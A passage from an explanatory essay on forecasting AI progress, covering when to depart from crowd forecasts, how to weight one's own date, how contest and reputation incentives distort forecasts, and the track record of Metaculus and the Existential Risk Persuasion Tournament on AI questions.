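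AI companies hold much information that forecasters never see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version and a confidential supplement, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The supplement included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. But confidential evidence can be weak, and evidence with a likelihood ratio close to one barely changes a forecast, however few people have seen it. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions.

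Prediction markets could absorb such information, but the people who have it may not be allowed to trade. OpenAI bans employees from using confidential information to bet on Polymarket and Kalshi, and it fired one who did, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). But someone who knew Google's list of the year's top searches appears to have bet on it before publication, so a market price can reflect confidential information that no trader has disclosed.

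Lewis's main objection is that most people who think they have decisive private evidence are mistaken. Experts may already know about the evidence and consider it too weak to discuss, or it may be irrelevant. He recommends estimating what the experts would believe after seeing the evidence, with a discount for one's attachment to it. If the employee's test result really has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the forecast should rise from 30% to 39%. Moving to 56% would overshoot by 17 points, almost twice the 9-point error of staying at 30%.

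### A crowd that is out of date

A forecast about AI can become outdated within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its Mythos model two months after that, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A one-off survey can't account for releases after it closes, and a forecasting platform updates only as fast as its users return to revise their forecasts. Metaculus also designed its community prediction to respond to big changes in opinion but be fairly insensitive to outliers. The first few people to raise their forecasts after a release are outliers, so the displayed number may not move until many others follow.

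A person who has read the new results can reasonably forecast ahead of the crowd during that gap. The mistake to avoid is treating the whole release as news, when forecasters knew that better models were coming. Suppose they expected a strong release with 60% probability, in which case they would put the milestone at 44%, and a weak one otherwise, in which case they would say 9%. Their forecast beforehand should be the weighted average:

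$$0.6\times 44\% + 0.4\times 9\% = 30\%$$

When the strong release arrives, the 30% forecast is too low, but it should rise only to 44%. If the forecasters had been 95% sure of a strong release, it should have risen even less.

Lewis, writing about moral opinion, accepts that deferring to others makes people slow to accept new arguments, but adds that this slowness also protects them from mistaken enthusiasm, which he thinks is more common. Forecasters face a similar risk in the days after a model launch, when the developer's chosen benchmark scores are public and outsiders have had little time to test the model. A launch can justify departing from the crowd only until most forecasters have returned to the question. After that, anyone who still wants to give a higher number needs another reason.

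### Few forecasters

In a small crowd, one eccentric answer can move the median, and there may be nobody who knows the subject. The accuracy lost by having fewer forecasters depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors are independent, the typical error of nine people's average is nearly seven times that of 421 people's. If the correlation is 0.3, the typical error is only about 12% larger, so a small crowd can be almost as good as a large one, and it is normally still better than one of its members.

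Individuals should still give their own forecast some weight. If someone is as skilled as each of nine existing forecasters, and their errors resemble the others' errors as much as those resemble one another, they should give their own forecast a tenth of the total weight. With 421 existing forecasters, they should give it 1/422.

Sometimes there is no crowd. Lewis says he may be the world's leading expert on how much ill health a doctor prevents over a career, because hardly anyone else has studied it. He still asks whether many equally reasonable people would agree with him if they looked into the question. Since experts in other fields often distrust the kind of statistical methods he used, he is less confident in his answer than his own analysis suggests. A specialist who is among the first to forecast an obscure AI benchmark could ask the same question.

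### Mistakes the crowd shares

A poorly chosen reference class, meaning the set of past cases that forecasters use as a guide, can bias most of a crowd in the same direction. Suppose most forecasters predict next year's score on a benchmark by adding its average annual gain over the past five years, 8 points, even though the score rose by 20 points last year. If progress has sped up, their forecasts will all be too low.

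Someone who prefers the 20-point figure has identified a possible error but hasn't shown that it is one. A single year is a small sample, and others may have already considered that year's result and judged it a fluke. Lewis would ask, "How are you better?" A critic who is free of the crowd's bias may still know less about the subject, and even if they show that one group of experts is unreliable, another group may be better placed than they are.

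The case for departing is stronger when the error lies outside the crowd's expertise. Lewis gives the example of early astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build an engine to produce it. Questions about AI and biological weapons involve a similar split in expertise. A virologist may be the best judge of which laboratory steps novices fail at, but have no particular insight into how quickly AI models will learn to help with them. A forecaster can accept the virologist's judgment about the laboratory steps and still disagree about how quickly the models will improve.

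A crowd's record on resolved questions is more objective evidence. If its dates for similar milestones have repeatedly been a year too late, a forecaster can subtract a year without having to prove why. *Combination of Forecasts* describes a formal version, the Granger-Ramanathan method, which regresses past outcomes on several forecasts and includes a constant term to correct for any consistent bias. The method needs a series of past outcomes, so it can help with forecasts of annual benchmark scores but not with forecasts of a one-off event such as the full automation of AI research.

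### Different readings of the milestone

Two people who agree about the future can still give different forecasts if they read the question differently. A forecaster who overlooks the words "or expects" in Anthropic's threshold for automated research will predict when progress doubles, while a more careful reader will predict when Anthropic says a doubling is coming. If half the crowd gives 10% on the first reading and the other half gives 50% on the second, the median is 30%, which isn't a good forecast of either event.

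Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a contract. Only the criteria determine the outcome, and the background text normally doesn't affect it. When two diligent readers interpret the criteria differently, one of them is likely to get a poor score, and the crowd forecast becomes less informative. Administrators can clarify a question while it is open. If events don't fit the wording, they can annul the question, and nobody receives a score. Someone who suspects that the crowd has misread a question can ask for a clarification before relying on their own reading.

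Careful reading of the question is a legitimate advantage, and perhaps the easiest one to verify, because anyone can check the wording. Forecasters who simply prefer their own definition don't have this advantage. If they think "real" automation of research requires more than the question does, their later date is compatible with the crowd's earlier one. They should publish it as the answer to a separate question, and they have no reason to depart from the crowd on the original one.

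### How much weight to give one's own date

Most of these reasons justify moving part of the way from the crowd's forecast to one's own. For dates, a standard formula gives the best compromise. Let $c$ be the typical size of the crowd's error in years, $i$ the typical size of the individual's, and $r$ the correlation between the two errors. If the individual puts a weight of $w$ on their own date and $1-w$ on the crowd's, the variance of the combined error is

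$$w^2i^2+(1-w)^2c^2+2w(1-w)\,r\,c\,i$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this variance as small as possible:

$$w=\frac{c^2-r\,c\,i}{c^2+i^2-2\,r\,c\,i}$$

Bates and Granger introduced this approach in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022).

Suppose the crowd is typically wrong by two years, the individual by three, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The numerator is 4 − 3 = 1 and the denominator is 4 + 9 − 6 = 7, so the individual's date gets a weight of one seventh. If the crowd forecasts 2035 and the individual forecasts 2028, the best combined estimate is 2034. Combining the forecasts reduces the typical error from the crowd's 2 years to about 1.96, a gain of only roughly two weeks, while relying on the individual alone would raise it to 3 years.

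The best weight for the individual's date falls to zero when $r = c/i$, which is two thirds in this example. At that point, including the individual's date doesn't improve the crowd's forecast. The table shows the best weight for other combinations of $r$ and $i$ when the crowd's typical error is two years.

| Correlation between errors | Individual's error 1.5 years | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
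|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 50% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 50% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 89% | 50% | 0% | −14% |

A less accurate individual can deserve substantial weight if their errors differ from the crowd's. If the errors are uncorrelated, even someone whose typical error is twice the crowd's should get 20% of the weight. An individual who is more accurate than the crowd always gets more than half the weight, and one who is equally accurate gets half unless their errors are perfectly correlated with the crowd's.

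The negative weight in the corner of the table means that the best estimate is the crowd's date moved away from the individual's. If the crowd says 2035 and the individual says 2028, the formula gives 2036. The individual in this case makes much the same mistakes as the crowd, only larger, so the gap between their dates suggests which way the crowd is wrong. Few people know their correlation with the crowd well enough to act on this, so it is safer for them to give their own date no weight.

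An ordinary member of a large crowd has reason to give their own forecast almost no weight. If everyone is equally skilled and every pair of forecasters has the same correlation, the formula gives a weight of $1/(n+1)$ to someone comparing themselves with $n$ others. This produces the tenth for nine others and the one part in 422 for 421 others. A person deserves more weight only if they are more accurate than the others or make different mistakes. A separate method or private data can provide that independence, but another reading of the same benchmark charts probably can't.

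The formula assumes that neither forecast is consistently too early or too late, and that error sizes stay stable over time. People also have to estimate $c$, $i$ and $r$, and they do it badly. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes a long-standing puzzle in economics, where simple combinations keep outperforming sophisticated ones with supposedly optimal weights. For distant AI milestones there are few past errors to use, so the formula is better suited to testing a claim than to producing a date. Anyone who gives their own forecast most of the weight should be able to explain why they expect to be more accurate than the crowd.

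### Publishing an independent impression

A forecaster who has worked out such a compromise has two numbers they could honestly report. In the example, 2028 is their independent impression and 2034 is their all-things-considered forecast. In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2021), recommends keeping track of both, saying which one is being reported, and using the all-things-considered forecast for decisions. An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments and leaves out only the fact that those people believe what they do. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, makes a related distinction when it adjusts its model's output before giving a final forecast.

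Forecasters who publish their independent impressions keep the crowd from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose three equally good forecasters have separate evidence about a milestone's date. Ana's points to 2028, while Ben's and Chloe's each point to 2034. Ana publishes first. Ben averages her date with his own and publishes 2031. Chloe averages both published dates with her own 2034 and also gets 2031.

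| Forecaster | Independent impression | Date published after deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2028 |
| Ben | 2034 | 2031 |
| Chloe | 2034 | 2031 |
| Average | 2032 | 2030 |

Ana's evidence enters the published average through her own forecast, Ben's, and Chloe's, which draws on the other two, so it gets two thirds of the total weight instead of one third. Ben's evidence gets two ninths and Chloe's gets one ninth. The group also looks more certain than it should, because the published dates span three years while the impressions span six. If all three had published their impressions, anyone could have averaged them to get 2032, and each forecaster could then have adopted that date privately.

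The order of speaking matters even between two people. *EA Concepts* gives an example in which Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and Max thinks 80%. Aaron speaks first, so Max averages the two forecasts and reports 70%. Aaron then averages that 70% with his own 60% and gets 65%. They follow the same rule but end up with different forecasts because Max's 70% already included Aaron's opinion.

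*Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* points out that a forecaster can help the group while looking bad individually. Suppose two people predict 2030, a third predicts 2045, and the milestone arrives in 2034. The third person is wrong by 11 years and the other two by four, yet including the third forecast moves the average from 2030 to 2035, one year off. Prizes and reputation may therefore discourage forecasters from posting the number most useful to others.

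Keeping the two numbers apart is difficult. Commenters on Aird's essay doubted anyone could do it for long, since other people's opinions gradually shape what seems convincing. Writing an impression down before looking at the crowd forecast at least preserves the original. Katja Grace, who popularised the distinction around 2017, suggested in the discussion behind *Impression track records* that people should record how their impressions turn out as well as their final beliefs. With enough resolved questions, forecasters could use such a record to estimate $i$ and $r$ for the formula.

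### Preparing for an early date without predicting one

Someone can agree with the crowd's forecast and still have good reason to prepare for a milestone to come early. Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if a dangerous capability arrived. They are worth buying at any probability above 10%, so a planner who accepts the crowd's 30% should buy them, as should the employee whose private evidence justifies 56%. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if the safeguards cost between $3 million and $5.6 million.

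The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs one unit and each year of being late costs nine. Moving the deadline slightly earlier wastes money if the milestone hasn't arrived by then, but saves nine times as much if it has. The expected cost and saving are equal at the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived. Someone whose median is 2034, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2029, should therefore aim to be ready in 2029 but still report 2034 as their median.

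Anthropic's 2025 rule for models it couldn't show to be below a threshold was this kind of preparation. A laboratory may plan for a milestone in 2029 without expecting it that year, so counting the plan as a forecast will make the crowd's date look earlier than it is.

Forecasters cause a related problem if they move their dates earlier to be safe. Suppose a forecaster believes the 2034 distribution but publishes one shifted three years earlier as a warning. A planner who uses its 10% point will prepare for 2026 instead of 2029. The planner had already allowed for the serious consequences of being late, so the shift adds the same caution a second time.

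## Incentives to stand apart from the crowd, or to follow it

Some forecasters publish an early date as a warning because they want to help. Others adjust their numbers to win a prize, protect a reputation or promote a company. Their forecasts can differ from the crowd forecast or match it for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

### Payment by score and payment by rank

Suppose someone gives an event a 70% chance and will receive $100 minus $100 times their Brier score. If they report 70%, their expected Brier score is 0.21 and their expected payment is $79. If they report 100%, the figures are 0.30 and $70. A person who believes $p$ and reports $q$ has an expected Brier score of

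$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

so any gap between report and belief costs them the square of that gap.

Suppose ten people all believe 70%, and a single prize goes to whoever has the lowest Brier score, with a random draw to break ties. If everyone reports 70%, each person wins one time in ten. If one of them reports 100%, that person wins alone whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Their expected Brier score is worse, but they win nothing whether they finish second or last.

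Reporting 71% would win just as often, provided the other nine stayed at 70%. But they can reason the same way and report 72%, so the reports climb towards 100%. Once most people report 100%, someone can do better by switching to 0% and winning whenever the event doesn't happen. One stable outcome has seven people reporting 100% and three reporting 0%. Each then wins one time in ten, as before, and anyone who changed their report would win less often. The mean of the ten reports is still 70%, but the median is 100%.

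Most people care about accuracy as well as rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who predict one event and want both to score well and to beat each other. In the model, the forecasters typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and has a rival reporting 90%. If she reports 80%, she expects to win only 20% of the time, when the event doesn't happen. If she reports anything above 90%, she expects to win 80% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues also cite the winner of a 2017 contest on US college basketball, who modelled the other entrants' likely submissions and then searched for the entry with the best chance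 of finishing in the top five.

Forecasters have less to gain from distorting their forecasts in tournaments with more questions, because luck averages out. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect forecaster in a five-question tournament with 30 other entrants. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five. With about ten or more questions, distorting one of them helped much less.

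Even a very long contest doesn't make everyone report honestly. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a clear leader can gain by moving their forecasts towards the others'. Suppose the leader correctly gives one answer a 90% chance on each of 32 questions, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. A leader who reports 90% loses if ten or more of those answers turn out wrong, whereas one who reports 70% still wins with twelve wrong. The incentive to hedge is slight in this case, because ten or more would go wrong in only about one contest in 1,200.

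### Points, prizes and copying on forecasting platforms

The peer score compares forecasters with one another, but it is still proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true probabilities. Subtracting the average of the other forecasters' log scores can't change which report is best, because that average doesn't depend on one's own report. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, used the same idea to design payments that reward better forecasters without encouraging them to misreport.

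Someone trying to rank first, however, has an incentive to exaggerate. In the ten-person example, if everyone reports 70%, each gets a peer score of zero. Metaculus accepts probabilities up to 99.9%, and one forecaster who entered that instead would score +36 if the event happened and −570 if it didn't. If 70% is the right probability, that forecaster's expected score is about −146, but they would still come first seven times in ten.

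Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question, but it also rewards risk. If a forecaster is certain to total 100 points, the squared total is 10,000, while equal chances of 0 and 200 points give an average squared total of 20,000. Metaculus calls the system "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, where luck affects the totals less. It also gives medals to the top performers, which gives forecasters another reason to care about rank.

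Prizes can discourage people from sharing evidence too. Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament had a $50,000 prize and drew very few forecasts in its first round. According to Sempere and Lawsen, the organisers required each participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. Sempere and Lawsen also heard from one of the site's top ten forecasters, who had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share.

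Some scoring systems reward following the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen thought that, under the points system Metaculus used in 2021, a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median on every question. People who do this rarely update their forecasts, so they slow the crowd's response to news.

The way a platform scores questions that resolve early can also distort forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, scored a forecast only on the time before the question resolved, so if that happened within weeks, those weeks counted as the whole record. Sempere and Lawsen considered an event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, on a question that would otherwise resolve "No" after a year. They found that forecasters would score best by reporting 74% during the first two weeks. Metaculus avoids this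 by including the time between early resolution and the scheduled close in the average, with a score of zero. Even under a sound rule, impatience can distort forecasts. One forecaster on a third platform wrote that a "Yes" would earn a lot of points, while a "No" was five years away, when he probably wouldn't care.

### Reputation and bold dates

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares forecasters who want to look well informed with forecasters who want to win a contest. In its model, all forecasters share the same public information, and each also has some private evidence. If the public information points to 2040 for a milestone, one forecaster's private evidence points to 2032, and the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2036.

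A forecaster expects the milestone in about 2036. If she publishes that date and her audience assumes she is honest, it will infer that her private evidence pointed to 2032, which she expects to look four years off. If she instead publishes 2038, which is closer to the consensus, the audience will infer that her evidence pointed to 2036, her best guess at the truth, and she will seem better informed.

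In a large contest where the most accurate forecasters share the prize, she has the opposite incentive. Few rivals will be right if the milestone arrives far from 2040, so she moves her forecast away from that date, giving up a little accuracy for a chance to share the prize with fewer people. If everyone does this, she publishes 2035.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on private evidence | Date she publishes |
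|---|---|---|
| The smallest expected error | 50% | 2036 |
| To look well informed to a trusting audience | 25% | 2038 |
| To win a large contest | 62% | 2035 |

The calculation assumes normally distributed errors, independent private evidence and a forecaster who knows no more about her own skill than the audience does. If she knows she is skilled, she has a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people tend to depart further from the consensus. An audience that understands her incentives won't take a forecast of 2038 literally. She may then be able to tell them only whether her evidence points to a date earlier or later than 2040.

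Forecasters may want to be the one who got it right even without a formal contest. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that people with limited attention remember who came first more easily than the size of each forecaster's error. A bold date can therefore bring publicity that a slightly more accurate but ordinary one wouldn't. A bold date may also reflect no private evidence. If a very large number of contestants have only the same public information, their forecasts spread out to match the probabilities it implies. When that information gives a 10% chance of arrival before 2030, about a tenth of the contestants will name a date before 2030.

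Fear of looking foolish can lead people to follow the crowd. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explains the model's key assumption that able managers see parts of the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise, so agreement looks like a sign of ability. Because an investment's value is partly unpredictable, able managers can fail together, and a manager who made the same choice as the others shares the blame. In a comment on the model, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding can occur even when able managers' information is not correlated.

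Economic forecasters seem to exaggerate more than they herd. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) analysed a magazine's survey of US growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that honest forecasting would imply. But overconfident forecasters would produce the same result without exaggerating strategically. Forecasts in an anonymous survey were even more spread out, which counts somewhat against the idea that forecasters exaggerate to win public credit. That evidence is weaker because many forecasters seem to submit the same number to both kinds of survey.

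*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, also provides some evidence on reputation from a laboratory experiment. Participants who wanted to seem well informed were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, because weaker public expectations give forecasters less reason to move their forecasts towards them.

### When exaggeration improves the average

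Suppose the milestone in the example will arrive in 2032, and many forecasters have independent private evidence that averages out at that date. Their honest forecasts average 2036, because each person gives half the weight to the same public information. Their contest forecasts average 2035, a year closer to the truth, because competitors exaggerate their private information and so partly correct the simple average's excessive weight on what everyone knows. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) proves a general version of this result for contests in which the closest numerical forecast wins and each person has one shared and one private piece of information.

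An organiser with honest forecasts can make that correction by extremizing them. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the best extremizing methods consistently beat simple averaging in practice. The benefit of competition also depends on people having private information. The ten people who all believed 70% had none, and competition moved their median from a sensible 70% to 100%.

### Contests that reward honesty

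Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have better odds. With $n$ entrants and one question, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(S_i-\bar S_{-i}\right)$$

where $S_i$ is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score, and $\bar S_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. In the ten-person example, honest forecasters each have a 10% chance. Someone who switches to 100% has a 10.9% chance if the event happens and 4.9% if it doesn't, or 9.1% on average. Exaggerating now lowers the chance of winning.

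However, luck still largely decides the winner. With $n$ forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster among ten would win at most 20% of the time. A second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. But forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs only if learning about one question wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about another, which is unlikely for a set of benchmarks that all depend on the same new models. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses a looser standard for such cases, under which forecasters have no reason to report anything more than a set distance from their true beliefs.

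### Commercial motives

Some forecasters gain from being believed, regardless of how they rank against others. Marinovic and colleagues give the examples of managers who want investors to think well of their company and analysts whose optimism may bring their employers banking business. They cite evidence that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy. In their model, commercial incentives bias well-informed forecasters more than poorly informed ones. But they also cite a study suggesting that personal reputation restrains analysts with conflicts of interest. The head of an AI company has a similar interest in how investors see its future models, although evidence from finance can't show how large the resulting bias would be.

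### Telling a strategic departure from an informed one

With enough resolved questions, readers can compare how far a forecaster departed from the crowd with how far the outcome did. Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss tests based on this idea. For an honest forecaster, the two distances match on average. In the milestone example, the outcome differs from the crowd's forecast of 2040 by an average of four years. The contest forecaster departs by five, a sign of exaggeration, while the forecaster protecting her reputation departs by only two. The test can't distinguish strategy from sincere overconfidence, and it can mislead when one surprise affects many questions at once.

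Judging a single forecast requires considering the forecaster's reasons and incentives. Someone with real evidence can often point to a test result or a detail of the resolution criteria that others can check. A failure to give reasons is less informative in a prize contest, where even well-informed people benefit from keeping their reasons private. It also helps to know whether the forecaster was competing for first place, and whether they gave the same number when rank didn't matter.

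An executive who gains from predicting an early date may also have seen unpublished results, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. How much the prediction should change a crowd forecast depends on how much more likely the executive is to make it with good results than without them. If the chance is 90% with good results and 80% without, the prediction should raise a crowd forecast of 30% only to about 33%. If the chances are 60% and 20%, perhaps because the company would rather play the milestone down, it should raise the forecast to 56%.

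## The record on resolved questions about AI progress

Resolved questions are the most direct evidence on whether crowds or individuals forecast AI better, but there are few of them. Metaculus had 152 by early 2023, and studies of them mostly compare the crowd with a simple baseline, such as always predicting 50%. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead compares a crowd with its own members.

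### Metaculus questions up to 2023

Four reviews published between 2021 and 2023 reached different conclusions about the Metaculus crowd's AI forecasts, partly because they scored different forecasts on different kinds of question. They variously found that the crowd expected too much progress, did barely better than chance, did much better than chance, and had no overall bias.

The July 2021 review began with 259 AI questions, of which 64 had resolved. It assessed the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Of the resolved questions, 41 were yes-or-no, mostly about whether some advance would happen by a deadline within the year. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the 41 would happen, and 11 did. If the crowd had been well calibrated and the questions independent, there would have been about a 1-in-40 chance of a total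 that low. The questions were not independent, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes the evidence for a bias towards fast progress as weak and inconclusive. On 16 numerical questions, the errors were large but fell equally in both directions. Only two answers fell within the crowd's middle 50% range, compared with the eight or so expected from a well-calibrated crowd.

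In March 2023, another review found that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, against 0.126 across the whole site. Always predicting the AI questions' base rate, 36.5%, would have scored 0.232. Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved by then (a different 64 from the 2021 review's), the score was 0.207.

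The remaining gap between AI and other topics may be partly due to difficulty, if fewer of the AI questions had near-certain answers. Metaculus also simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than its actual score of 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The score is therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it.

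The crowd did much worse when questions were still far from resolving. A year before resolution, its Brier score was 0.254 on AI questions, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, and 0.145 across all topics. Only 13 AI questions had been open that long, so the AI score is rough.

Metaculus scored numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of every forecast of the form "the answer will be below $x$". The community prediction scored 0.096 on 88 AI questions, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The AI questions also provide a small test of extremizing. The Metaculus Prediction, which weighted and extremized users' forecasts, beat the community prediction on yes-or-no questions (0.182 against 0.207) but did slightly worse on numerical ones (0.103 against 0.096). One of the analysis's authors explained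 that the crowd was already overconfident on the worst numerical questions and that extremizing made it more so.

Prieto's July 2023 review covered a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. The forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both growth in computing power and the number of papers in various subfields. Prieto doubts that all of these quantities measure AI progress, since many of the supercomputers in the computing questions mainly run numerical simulations.

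| Review | Forecast it scored | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Community prediction, a quarter of the way through | 11 of 41 advances happened, about 17 expected |
| March 2023 | Community prediction, averaged over time | Brier score 0.237 on a subset of AI questions |
| Metaculus, 2023 | Community prediction, averaged over time | Brier score 0.207 on 64 questions |
| Prieto, July 2023 | Metaculus Prediction when questions closed | No overall bias, but benchmark progress underestimated |

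A crowd can therefore be too optimistic about whether a particular advance will meet a deadline and too pessimistic about benchmark scores. A reader who wants to correct a forecast for bias should use the record for that type of question, because the overall average bias of zero applies to neither type.

None of the four reviews shows whether the crowd beat individual experts. Prieto comes closest, with an earlier set of questions answered by a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged a log score of 1.77 on numerical questions, against 0.70 for the later tournament (higher is better). But the questions differed, and only 11 of the earlier numerical questions had resolved. In the later tournament, questions with close to 100 forecasters had no better scores than those with about 25, as we would expect if forecasters' errors were correlated.

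The reviews are also old. Prieto notes that most of the tournament's questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The community prediction's more recent average peer score covers every topic on the site, so it can't show whether the crowd has improved at forecasting AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, although *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two figures. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later debated them in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts as they went. The organisers offered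 prizes for accuracy and encouraged participants to write reasons that would improve others' forecasts. Forecasting ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four concerned AI performance on tests: the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the MMLU benchmark of multiple-choice exams, the QuALITY benchmark of reading comprehension, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

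| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Each of the four test results favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. But the same few generations of language models produced the high scores on all four tests. If we treat the four as one result, it favours the experts by only about three to one.

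Over all 38 questions, though, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

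The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but they were closer to the truth only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may reflect knowledge of the field or a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot from technology, and these results don't show which. The debates between the groups make it even harder to tell, because the superforecasters may have learned some of what the experts knew before giving their final answers.

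The case for the crowd rests on comparing its median forecast with individual forecasts. The median was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which would put it ahead of about 84% of participants if scores follow a normal distribution. The average of all entrants did equally well in the 508-person contest that Isegoria described. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

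But a median cannot remove an error that nearly everyone shares. On the four AI tests, any mixture of the two groups' probabilities would have scored worse than the experts' probabilities alone. On the two climate questions, the superforecasters' probabilities alone would have scored better than a mixture. Someone in 2022 could have done better by following the experts on AI and the superforecasters on climate, but would have needed to know in advance which group to follow on each subject.

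*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites work by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Together with Prieto's results, this makes underestimation of benchmark scores the most consistent finding in the record. The three sources are not fully independent, though, because Steinhardt's test and the tournament both included MATH.

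### Trend extrapolation

The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two mechanical rules on the tournament's questions. One predicted no change, and the other extrapolated the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Their median forecast did not beat trend extrapolation, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

The Institute notes that many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Neither description fits AI benchmarks. A forecaster who assumed no change would have missed all four of the AI results above. The finding shows that forecasters added little to simple rules across a mixed set of subjects, but not how well extrapolation would have done on AI alone.

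*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, cited a long-term study in which political experts forecast less accurately than crude statistical extrapolations. The paper still gave reasons for optimism about AI experts. Progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been impressively regular over long periods, as had AI performance on several tasks, and experts could use those trends in their forecasts.

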